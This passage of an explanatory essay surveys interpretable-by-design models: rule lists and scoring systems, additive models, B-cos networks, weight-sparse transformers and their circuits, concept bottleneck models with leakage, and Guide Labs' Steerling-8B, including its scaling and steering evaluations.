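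People can also use inexact explanations. Rudin concedes that many explanation methods compute useful "summary statistics" of a model's predictions, and objects mainly to calling them explanations. One of her examples supports these methods more than she intends. John Zech and colleagues noticed that their network for reading X-rays was picking up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and described the equipment. Rudin writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. A developer looking for such a flaw needs only a hint, because she can erase the word and see whether the diagnosis changes. A summary that is wrong a tenth of the time is good enough for that, but not for the florist's letter, because the florist has no access to the model and can't check the summary.

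### Is there usually an accurate simple model?

Rudin's argument matters in practice mainly if simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones. She expects that they often are, because many different models can be nearly as accurate as the best one, which is also why explanations change when a lender retrains its network. She calls the set of all such models the Rashomon set, and argues that if it is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

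Rudin offers this as a theory that needs testing, and the size of the Rashomon set can't by itself guarantee that the set contains a simple model. Engineers can train any number of equally accurate image networks from different random starting weights without ever producing a short list of rules about pixels. The theory seems most plausible when the outcome depends a lot on things the data doesn't contain. For example, a man's age and criminal record don't reliably predict whether the police will arrest him again, so a simple rule may do about as well as a complex one. Rudin likewise traces large Rashomon sets to uncertainty in the data.

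For tables of data, she has some good examples. An algorithm called CORELS produced this complete model for predicting an arrest within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

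CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the resulting list of rules had similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS. But COMPAS is a weak baseline, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin herself says it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Better evidence comes from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on that data. In her team's earlier work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms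 differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

Rudin took part in most of this work, and all of it concerns data whose columns already mean something, which is a condition she states herself. One of her policy proposals would produce more independent evidence. Organisations that introduce a black box for high-stakes decisions would have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. (Her stronger proposal would ban the black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.)

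Photographs have no such columns, so Rudin's group added a layer to image networks that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. To classify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network compares its head, throat and feathers with typical examples and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. The network uses the similarities to classify the photograph, so they aren't a post-hoc explanation. But a deep network still computes them, so someone who sees two matching throats side by side can't tell whether the network matched their colour, their texture or the blur behind them.

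The case for restricting the form of the computation is weakest for language. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that earlier transparent models lacked the power for complex language tasks. They are more hopeful about recent designs, though most have been tried only at small or moderate scale.

### Five design principles

Gao, Meng and colleagues sort these designs by the principle behind them:

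- Functional transparency means building a model from operations that are themselves readable. Additive models and B-cos networks belong here, and so do Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put a curve that people can plot on every connection, but often train unstably and do worse than standard networks as they grow.
- Concept alignment makes internal variables correspond to human concepts, for example by forcing predictions through a concept bottleneck.
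- Representational decomposability keeps different kinds of information apart. A Backpack language model, for instance, stores several fixed meanings for each word and predicts from a weighted sum of them.
- Explicit modularization splits a model into experts and uses a router to choose which of them process each input, which makes the route visible, although designers usually optimise routers to spread the work evenly and not to give each expert a recognisable subject.
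- Latent sparsity induction trains an otherwise standard network to use few of its connections or units, as in weight-sparse transformers.

According to the survey, a method is interpretable by design if its interpretable components lie on the path to the output, so that changing them directly changes the result. Many neurons in an ordinary network also lie on that path, so whether a method meets this definition depends almost entirely on whether its components are interpretable. Gao, Meng and colleagues say that the field has no widely accepted way to measure this. Sparsity, for example, doesn't guarantee that each remaining part has a clear meaning.

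### One curve per input

An additive model gives each input a function of its own and adds up the results:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The traditional way to fit a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate function of each input, is to repeatedly adjust one function at a time to fit the error that the others leave. Newer versions train a small neural network for each input. Each network takes in a single number, so people can plot its output as a curve instead of reading its weights.

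Suppose the lender scores the risk of default from an applicant's debts as a percentage of her yearly income (d), the number of months her savings would last (s) and the age of her oldest account in years (a). The fitted functions are

f₁(d) = max(0, 0.05(d − 20))

f₂(s) = max(−0.5, 1 − 0.25s)

f₃(a) = max(−0.4, 0.6 − 0.1a)

and the starting value f₀ is −1.5. The lender converts the total into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−F)), and refuses anyone whose risk is above 50%, which means a total above 0. The florist's score is then:

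| Term | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −1.5 |
| Debts | 50% of income | +1.5 |
| Savings | 2 months | +0.5 |
| Oldest account | 10 years | −0.4 |
| Total | | +0.1 |

Her risk comes to 52%, so the lender refuses her. The curves also show her that a third month of savings would lower the total to −0.15 and the risk to 46%, which is low enough for the lender to accept her. Waiting another year wouldn't help, because the curve for account age is flat from ten years onwards. The impossibility theorem for input attribution doesn't apply here, because the lender publishes the whole curve instead of a single score.

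The explanation describes the model exactly, but it may be wrong about what causes defaults. People with savings may default less because they have steady jobs, but the curve will attribute the difference to their savings. If the florist fills her account with money borrowed from her brother, and the lender doesn't find out, she will pass without being any safer to lend to. A curve would have shown the same kind of mistake in the hospital model that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk of death, and a doctor could have corrected it by hand.

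Additive models can't represent inputs whose effects depend on each other, such as the mother's and brother's guarantees, x₁ and x₂. For the four combinations of full and absent guarantees, the best additive model is the linear one that LIME fits, which is off by 0.25 in each case. The usual remedy is to add functions of two inputs. Here, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ gets all four cases right, and people can still read a function of two inputs as a coloured grid. But 40 inputs make 780 pairs, which is too many grids for anyone to study, so researchers try to keep only the pairs that matter most.

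Doctors and criminologists have long used an even simpler form, in which each factor adds or subtracts a whole number of points. Rudin gives an example that uses five terms to predict arrest within three years of release. Scores run from −1 to 4, and the published risks, from 11.9% to 95.3%, fit the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)). People used to choose the points by hand, which took one of Rudin's collaborators months. With 20 candidate factors and −10 to 10 points for each, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible scoring systems. The RiskSLIM algorithm finds the best one, or nearly the best, within minutes for a moderate number of factors. Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model to whole numbers is quicker but tends to be less accurate.

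### A network that reduces to one linear map

A curve for a single pixel would be useless, because a pixel means nothing without its neighbours. B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, keep many layers but change what each unit computes. In an ordinary unit with a weight vector w of length 1, the weighted sum of the inputs equals ‖x‖c, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and c is the cosine of the angle between x and w. A B-cos unit instead computes

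B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |c|^B · sign(c)

With B = 1, this is the ordinary sum. With a larger B, the unit responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights.

Suppose the input is (3, 4), which has length 5, and B = 2. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input, so c = 1 and the output is 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has c = 0.6, so its output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, whereas an ordinary unit with the same weights would output 3. A high score for the right label therefore requires training to turn the weights towards patterns that occur in the images.

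The same output can be written as a weighted sum, |c|^(B−1) · (w · x), whose weights depend on the input. For the second unit and this input, these effective weights are (0.6, 0). Each layer thus multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrices of all L layers multiply into one:

y = W_L(x) · … · W₂(x) · W₁(x) · x = W(x) · x

Multiplying each entry in a label's row of W(x) by the corresponding pixel gives contributions that add up exactly to the label's score. A network whose units replace negative sums with zero also allows this if it has no constants, because it too reduces to one matrix for each input. The B-cos transform adds pressure for the weights to align with the input, which should make the matrix look like something in the image.

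The summary is exact for one input, but people can easily misread it as showing how the output would change if the input did. In the example with effective weights (0.6, 0), the second input contributes 0 × 4 = 0. But if it rises from 4 to 5, the angle widens and the output falls from 1.8 to 1.54. An input that contributes nothing can affect the output because W(x) changes with x. A radiologist could use such a map to see how the score for this X-ray breaks down, but not to predict the score for a slightly different one.

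Gao, Meng and colleagues list reduced expressivity and less efficient training as the main drawbacks of functional transparency in general, but they give no accuracy figures for B-cos networks. The restriction could plausibly reduce accuracy, since a unit can't respond strongly to several very different patterns. Researchers have since converted trained language models into B-cos models and trained them further, instead of starting from scratch.

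### Transformers made mostly of zeros

A transformer that writes text is harder to restrict, because developers don't know in advance what form its computations should take. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted only the number of connections. They reasoned that a neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, so the network has less opportunity for superposition.

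They trained models in the style of GPT-2 on Python code, most of them with eight layers. After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights in each matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix had the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 and could keep half of them, 0.3 and 0.05 would become zero. The procedure still calculates updates for weights at zero, so they may later grow enough to displace others. All the weights may be nonzero at first, and the number allowed then falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. They also limited the activations so that about one in four is nonzero.

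To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still reach an average loss of 0.15 (a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer) with every other part frozen at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by counting its connections. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights nonzero) that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze the circuit and left everything else running, performance on the task collapsed.

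One task is to close a string in Python, which has to end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it signals that a string begins there. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

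The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other individual values) and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of what they connect to plays no part in this task.

Another circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or, if the list is nested, two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Leo Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, which correctly leads to two closing brackets, but two brackets in forty tokens average 0.05, which leads to only one. The complete model did make this mistake on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The complete model also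 closed a simple list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained extra opening brackets.

These failures are better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit is, because the researchers used the explanation to predict behaviour they hadn't yet observed, then checked the prediction on the intact model. But the circuit is less tidy than the short account suggests. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out have another 1,217. The researchers also hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

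### Small circuits and faithful ones

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated the main results but argued that the circuits may not reflect the model's "true computations". There is some reason to worry about this, because the search favors any small part that can do the task while the rest of the model is held fixed, and the whole model may not use that part to do the task.

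Leo Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful under a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Under that test, researchers should be able to swap any two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing, and to replace an irrelevant node's value with any value it normally takes. A test that only freezes irrelevant nodes at their averages is easier to pass. The predicted failures support the bracket circuit, but for most of the 20 tasks, the published evidence is that the circuit is small, that it does the task when isolated, and that freezing it harms performance.

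Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked about single weights instead of circuits, and about all kinds of text instead of one task. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied:

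recovery = 1 − (error with the weight restored there − original error) / (error without the weight − original error)

Restoring the weight only where a good rule applies undoes most of the error that removing the weight caused. A second test catches rules that are too broad by restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should undo very little of the error. Suppose that removing a weight adds 10 units of error. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves 2 units, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 9, the inverse recovery is 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

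| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

These figures come from the strictest version of the test, which uses ten new samples of text. Comparing Drori's two models is most informative because they share an architecture but differ in sparsity. Sparse training clearly helps, especially for weights with a large effect, about a quarter of which passed in the sparse models. But at least 85% of the remaining weights have no reliable short description of this kind. Some may need a longer rule, and the test covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even so, a person couldn't yet read one of these models from beginning to end.

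### The price of sparsity

At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the model worse at predicting code. Adding width while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model better at predicting code, so in principle a developer could make a model easier to read by making it larger. However, Leo Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run.

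Part of this is due to hardware. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with its circuits for dense blocks and about 60 trillion with the rest. Better software would help, but the team thinks that these models can never be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody will train a leading model this way. In a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao called the expense of training a "terrible cost" and said the team accepts the downside of having to train a new model because the resulting circuits are so clean.

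The team also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Follow-up work has not clearly raised this limit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million weights that choose steps in computer-checked proofs. In the sparsest, 10% of the weights (about 42 million) are nonzero, compared with 0.1% in Leo Gao's sparsest models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons are active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero. In its small models, moderately wider layers could make up for extreme sparsity. This is encouraging, but expecting the same of large models is an extrapolation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

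### From sparse models back to dense ones

Since companies will go on using dense models, Leo Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. If h_d is the dense model's activations at some point and h_s the sparse model's, each bridge has an encoder f and a decoder g such that

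f(h_d) ≈ h_s and g(h_s) ≈ h_d

Training also requires the final output to stay close to the dense model's when the computation switches from either model to the other at any of these points.

The researchers then looked for a value in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They calculated how this value differs between a single-quoted and a double-quoted string, translated the difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a value to make a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", which has to end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

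The team calls these results preliminary. They show that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and uses it, but not that it finds the opening mark and copies its type in the same two steps as the sparse model. The sparse model is only a substitute for the dense one, with the same weakness as the transcoders behind attribution graphs.

Another possibility is to make a dense model sparser after training, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does for attention. On two tasks with GPT-2, only about 40–50% of the most important attention heads were the same before and after. The paper presents this as expected, because the aim is to reorganise the computation into a simpler form. As with retraining for erasure tests, any explanation then applies to the new model, not the original.

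Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original. They replace a trained weight matrix W with the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A program chooses the nonzero entries so that hAB stays close to hW for activations h that the model produces. This method needs less than 1% of the data that comparable methods use to train their replacements. When the replacements matched the original model equally well, it usually needed fewer connections to reproduce a behaviour.

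Yan and colleagues applied this to a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the much smaller GPT-2. Small errors add up when every matrix changes at once, so they had to train GPT-2's nonzero entries further. It is not yet known whether the method would work on every matrix of a large model. Fewer connections make a circuit easier to trace, but people still have to work out what each unit represents.

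## Routing decisions through named concepts

With a sparse model, people train first and look for meanings afterwards. Developers can also choose the meanings in advance and make the network use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older version of this idea and tried it on X-rays of knees and photographs of birds. A concept here is a unit of meaning that a person recognises and that corresponds to a variable in the model. The network predicts a value for each concept on a fixed list, then works out its answer from those values alone:

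ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Given an X-ray x, g produces ĉ, which consists of ten numbers for features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs or a narrow gap in the joint. f uses only these numbers to predict ŷ, a grade for the severity of the arthritis. Both g and f may be networks that nobody can interpret, but a radiologist can inspect the ten numbers and change one to see how it affects the grade.

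Every training image needs correct values for the concepts as well as a correct answer. Joint training then minimises two losses at once:

error in the answer + λ × total error in the concepts

A small λ lets the network predict concepts less accurately when doing so improves its final answers. Koh and colleagues also tried two stricter schemes. In the independent scheme, g learns only to predict concepts, and f learns only from the correct concept values. In the sequential scheme, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.

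| Training | Error in X-ray grade (scale 0 to 3) | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck didn't make the knee predictions any worse. This isn't very surprising, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. For the birds, the network had to choose among 200 species using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the stricter schemes were over six percentage points less accurate.

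The jointly trained bottleneck also classified birds more accurately than an ordinary network when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% for the bottleneck. Because several species have black wings, the bottleneck learned that concept from images with several backgrounds and was less likely to confuse the wings with a background.

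### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken a blemish on the image for a bone spur, she can correct the bone spur value and have f recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the correct values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

No radiologist worked with the model in this experiment, and Koh and colleagues say that careful human studies would have to confirm the benefit. The simulation was even more favorable on the bird task, because Koh and colleagues had assigned attributes to whole species by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings. A "corrected" attribute therefore always matched the typical description of the species, even if the individual bird did not.

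Correcting a concept also changes only the model's prediction. A swollen knee is a sign of arthritis but doesn't cause it, so marking the knee as not swollen may lower the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling wouldn't treat the arthritis. A refused borrower could similarly misread an additive model's curve for savings as showing how saving more would change their chance of repaying.

Replacing predicted concept values with correct ones helped most in the independent scheme, where f had been trained on correct values. In a joint X-ray model that gave the concepts very little weight (λ = 0.01), the same corrections made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. The variables still had names like "bone spur", but f had learned to use them as signals of something else.

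### Leakage and side channels

Researchers call it leakage when a concept variable carries information that its name doesn't indicate. Suppose an employer's model has a variable named "sports" with a value of 0.9 for men who play a sport, 0.7 for women who do, and 0.1 for everyone else. If anything above 0.5 counts as "plays a sport", the variable is right about every applicant, so measuring its accuracy doesn't reveal the leakage. But if f rejects everyone below 0.8, it rejects all the women, including those who play a sport, and the explanation gives "sports" as the reason.

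The employer could detect this by setting the variable to exactly 1 for everyone who plays a sport. The women who play would then pass, even though the model had already classified them correctly as playing one. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would prevent gender from being encoded this way, but f could no longer distinguish confident predictions from doubtful ones. The independent scheme also helps, because it does not reward g for encoding gender in a variable about sport.

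*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds a training penalty that limits how much information the concepts carry. On bird photographs, accuracy rose steadily as the experimenters corrected more groups of concepts, which the paper takes as a sign of minimal leakage. The rise suggests that f uses the concepts in the sense their names imply. But correcting a concept overwrites whatever information its variable carried, so the rise is only indirect evidence about leakage in the uncorrected model, which people would normally use.

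Joint training encourages leakage most when the list of concepts is incomplete, because f then needs information that no concept is supposed to supply. A side channel, which is a direct path from the input to f, can supply this information openly and recover lost accuracy. But Koh and colleagues point out that it has a drawback, since it can also carry information that a concept already covers, so changing the concept may not change the decision. Suppose the lender's model has a concept for low savings and a side channel that receives the whole application. If an official sets the concept to zero and the florist is still refused, she might conclude that savings didn't matter, even though the side channel had picked up the low savings.

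Any list of concepts for language will be incomplete, so a language model will predict much worse without a side channel.

### Naming 33,732 concepts

Madsen and colleagues built the most ambitious example so far, Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights that Guide Labs released in February 2026. As of August, it was the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026). It generates text by diffusion, starting with a block of 64 masked tokens and filling them in over several steps, in any order, before moving on to the next block.

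Its training text needed concept labels, and no team of people could have labelled over a trillion tokens. Guide Labs automated the work in three stages:

1. A language model (Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights) read 44 million short passages and wrote 10 to 15 free-form tags for each, covering things like subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. Guide Labs discarded groups that didn't hang together, had the language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates. The finished label set has 33,732 entries, nearly all of them topics, with a few for tone, demographic references and alignment.
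3. A smaller model learned to assign these labels to new passages and then labelled about 11 billion of them.

Label quality fell slightly between the original tags and the third stage. A language model rated the labels' relevance to their passages from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, and the third stage's labels averaged 2.94 on passages held out of its training. Guide Labs counted a score of 2 as a success, meaning that the concept was at least minimally present. The concepts that the bottleneck was trained to treat as correct were therefore considerably less certain than a radiologist's note of a bone spur.

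The labels also apply to passages, not words. During training, Steerling-8B predicts the probability of each concept at every masked token, and the training procedure combines these into the probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the passage:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the result is 0.64. The concept loss compares this with the passage's label. A model can achieve a low loss by recognising the concept at any one token, so training doesn't penalise it for choosing the wrong token.

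### How the concepts add up to a word

In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a vector h for each position, and the logit of a possible word y is h · W_y, where W_y is a list of weights for that word. Steerling-8B has a concept module between these two steps. The module calculates an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each named concept, multiplies it by a direction Kᵢ that it has learned for that concept, and adds up the results:

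k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + kₙKₙ

It does the same for about 101,000 further concepts that have no names, which the model learned without labels, and this gives a second vector û. Whatever the two vectors fail to reproduce is the residual:

ε = h − k̂ − û

The logit is then a sum with one term for each concept:

ℓ_y = k₁(K₁ · W_y) + … + kₙ(Kₙ · W_y) + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose a model of this kind is writing the florist's letter, and the word "refused" has a logit of 2.0. The concept "irregular income" contributes +1.8, "savings" contributes −0.4, the residual contributes +0.6, and the unnamed concepts contribute nothing. The lender can subtract 1.8 to find that the logit would be 0.2 without "irregular income". It should do the same calculation for "approved", because removing a concept also changes the logits of other words, and the decision depends on which word has the higher logit.

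Now suppose that "irregular income" contributes +0.3, "savings" −0.2 and the residual +1.9. The logit is again exactly 2.0, and "irregular income" is still the top named concept, but removing it lowers the logit only to 1.7. The named concepts now account for too little of the logit to meet the coverage condition.

The sum k̂ + û + ε equals h exactly in both cases because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. This would be true for any concepts, including ones with random directions. When the finished model writes text without anyone intervening, all of h reaches the output, whereas f in the X-ray model receives only ten numbers. The word "bottleneck" therefore fits this design only loosely. The subtraction works only if the residual stays at its old value. If a program recalculated the residual after the lender removed "irregular income", it would add back exactly what the lender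 had removed.

So the concepts affect the model's decisions only to the extent that training makes the model use them. Besides the usual loss for predicting words and the concept loss, Guide Labs used a reconstruction loss, which shrinks the residual by training the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss. An independence loss discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating what the named ones represent. Guide Labs also randomly dropped parts of the residual during training so that the model wouldn't rely on it.

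To limit leakage, the procedure replaced the predicted named concepts with those from the labels every time at the start of training and about half the time later on. This is a partial version of the independent scheme for X-rays. The independence loss doesn't help with the "sports" example if both meanings are in the named part, because it only compares that part as a whole with the unnamed part.

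Guide Labs also tried leaving the residual out of a smaller model with a billion weights, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts, named or unnamed. The model became so much less capable that they kept the residual.

### What share do the concepts carry?

For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues report that concepts carry 87.6% of the output. They calculate this share from the sizes of the three parts of the logit, ignoring plus and minus signs:

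(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

This figure overstates how much of the logit a reader can interpret, because it includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 0.2, the unnamed ones 1.6 and the residual 0.2, the share would be 90%, although the named concepts would account for only a tenth of the logit. Ignoring the signs can also mislead. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual +1, the share is 91%, but the first two cancel out and the logit of 1 equals the residual. Anyone using the model for explanations needs to know the share of the named concepts alone and how often the parts cancel.

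### The cost in performance

To find out how much the concept module weakens a model, Madsen and colleagues trained families of small models with and without it. One pair of families wrote text token by token and the other used diffusion. Each family covered four compute budgets, and the whole experiment spanned three orders of magnitude. For each budget they estimated the best loss L a family could reach, then fitted

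L = a × C^α

where C is the amount of compute. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster.

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Reduction in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% without, 14.9% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% without, 15.3% with |

The results are evidence against a penalty that grows with scale, at least within the range tested. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others, although the results suggest this at face value. The list of concepts has the same length for every model, so the module takes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest one, leaving little for the rest, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts therefore perform unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look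 steep.

The curves from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly good for a much larger model, though a little too low.

Madsen and colleagues also found that interpretability improved with compute on all four of their measures: the accuracy of the concepts, the independence of the named and unnamed parts, the share carried by concepts, and how well the words each concept promotes match its name. Steerling-8B's results were mostly close to the predictions, except for the independence loss, where lower is better. Its loss was 1.55, better than the 2.16 predicted by a curve based on compute alone. But a second formula, which takes model size and amount of text separately and fitted the small diffusion models better, predicted 0.62, which would mean the two parts were much more entangled than expected.

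More training didn't always help within a single model either. During the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, the independence loss rose sharply. Guide Labs blamed this on a schedule that masked too much of the text, combined with the growing use of predicted concepts in place of the labels. The problem had not appeared in its small trial runs.

The main performance claim for Steerling-8B is that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), had described its performance as "within range" of models trained on 2 to 7 times more data. Neither comparison isolates how the concept module affects performance, because the other models also differ in their data and architecture. An otherwise identical model without the module would be a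 cleaner comparison.

Guide Labs made all of these measurements itself, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

### Do the names mean anything to people?

A language model can produce a fluent name for a group of tags that have nothing in common. Guide Labs therefore tested the names on people. For each concept, it listed the words that are unusually frequent in passages with that label, using the ratio

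lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "bouquet" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about floristry and 0.001% of words overall, its lift is 200.

Nine people saw such lists, without the names, for 100 concepts from all areas of the library. They wrote their own name for each list and rated how clearly the list pointed to a single idea. They judged the list to show a recognisable concept in 55% of the 303 responses, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%.

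Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Some were the library's own names for those concepts, some came from other participants, and the rest belonged to different concepts that were close either in the library's classification or in the meaning of their labels.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
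|---|---|
| Guide Labs' library | 3.98 |
| Other participants | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Neighbour in the classification | 2.08 |

The library's names scored well, and the wrong names scored low, which shows that people weren't just approving anything that sounded plausible. But the study tested only 34 concepts, about a thousandth of the library, and Madsen and colleagues call it a pilot that doesn't certify each concept individually.

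The study also tested only the concept names, not whether Steerling-8B's variables match them. The words came from the labelled passages rather than from the model, so people confirmed that "floristry" is a good name for text about flowers, but not that the variable with that name responds only to flowers. The evidence for that comes mostly from a language model, which compared each concept's name with the words that the concept's direction promotes and gave an average score of 3.77 out of 5. A variable named "sports" could get full marks for promoting "goal", "team" and "coach" and still carry information about gender.

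### Changing the output through the concepts

If the concepts control the output, amplifying one should change what the model writes. Guide Labs tested this on a late version from the main training run, using 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 |
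| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Concept's direction added inside the model | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Adding a concept's direction brought out the concept slightly more than asking for it did, but made the text worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model's training had not included such additions, which is the same objection they raise to post-hoc methods. They added a phase for this to the model's later training.

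An outside test was less favourable. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases, 144 of them with a hazard such as a dangerous combination of drugs, and asked it to flag the hazards. They then changed concepts to correct its mistakes, as Koh and colleagues had imagined a radiologist doing.

In the cases written by a physician, the model had caught 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between caught and missed hazards of that kind and set them to various levels. Setting them to zero worked best, correcting 17 of the 85 misses but losing 25 of the 47 caught hazards. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and lost 29 caught hazards, and the difference between the two results was well within chance (p = 0.84).

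Basu and colleagues also found that 99.92% of the concepts' activations were below 0.01. The concepts they had picked averaged only about 0.05 and barely differed between caught and missed hazards. It would be odd if removing such weak signals had selectively changed a third of the answers. They think the changes came from disturbing the text in general, and the results with random concepts support this.

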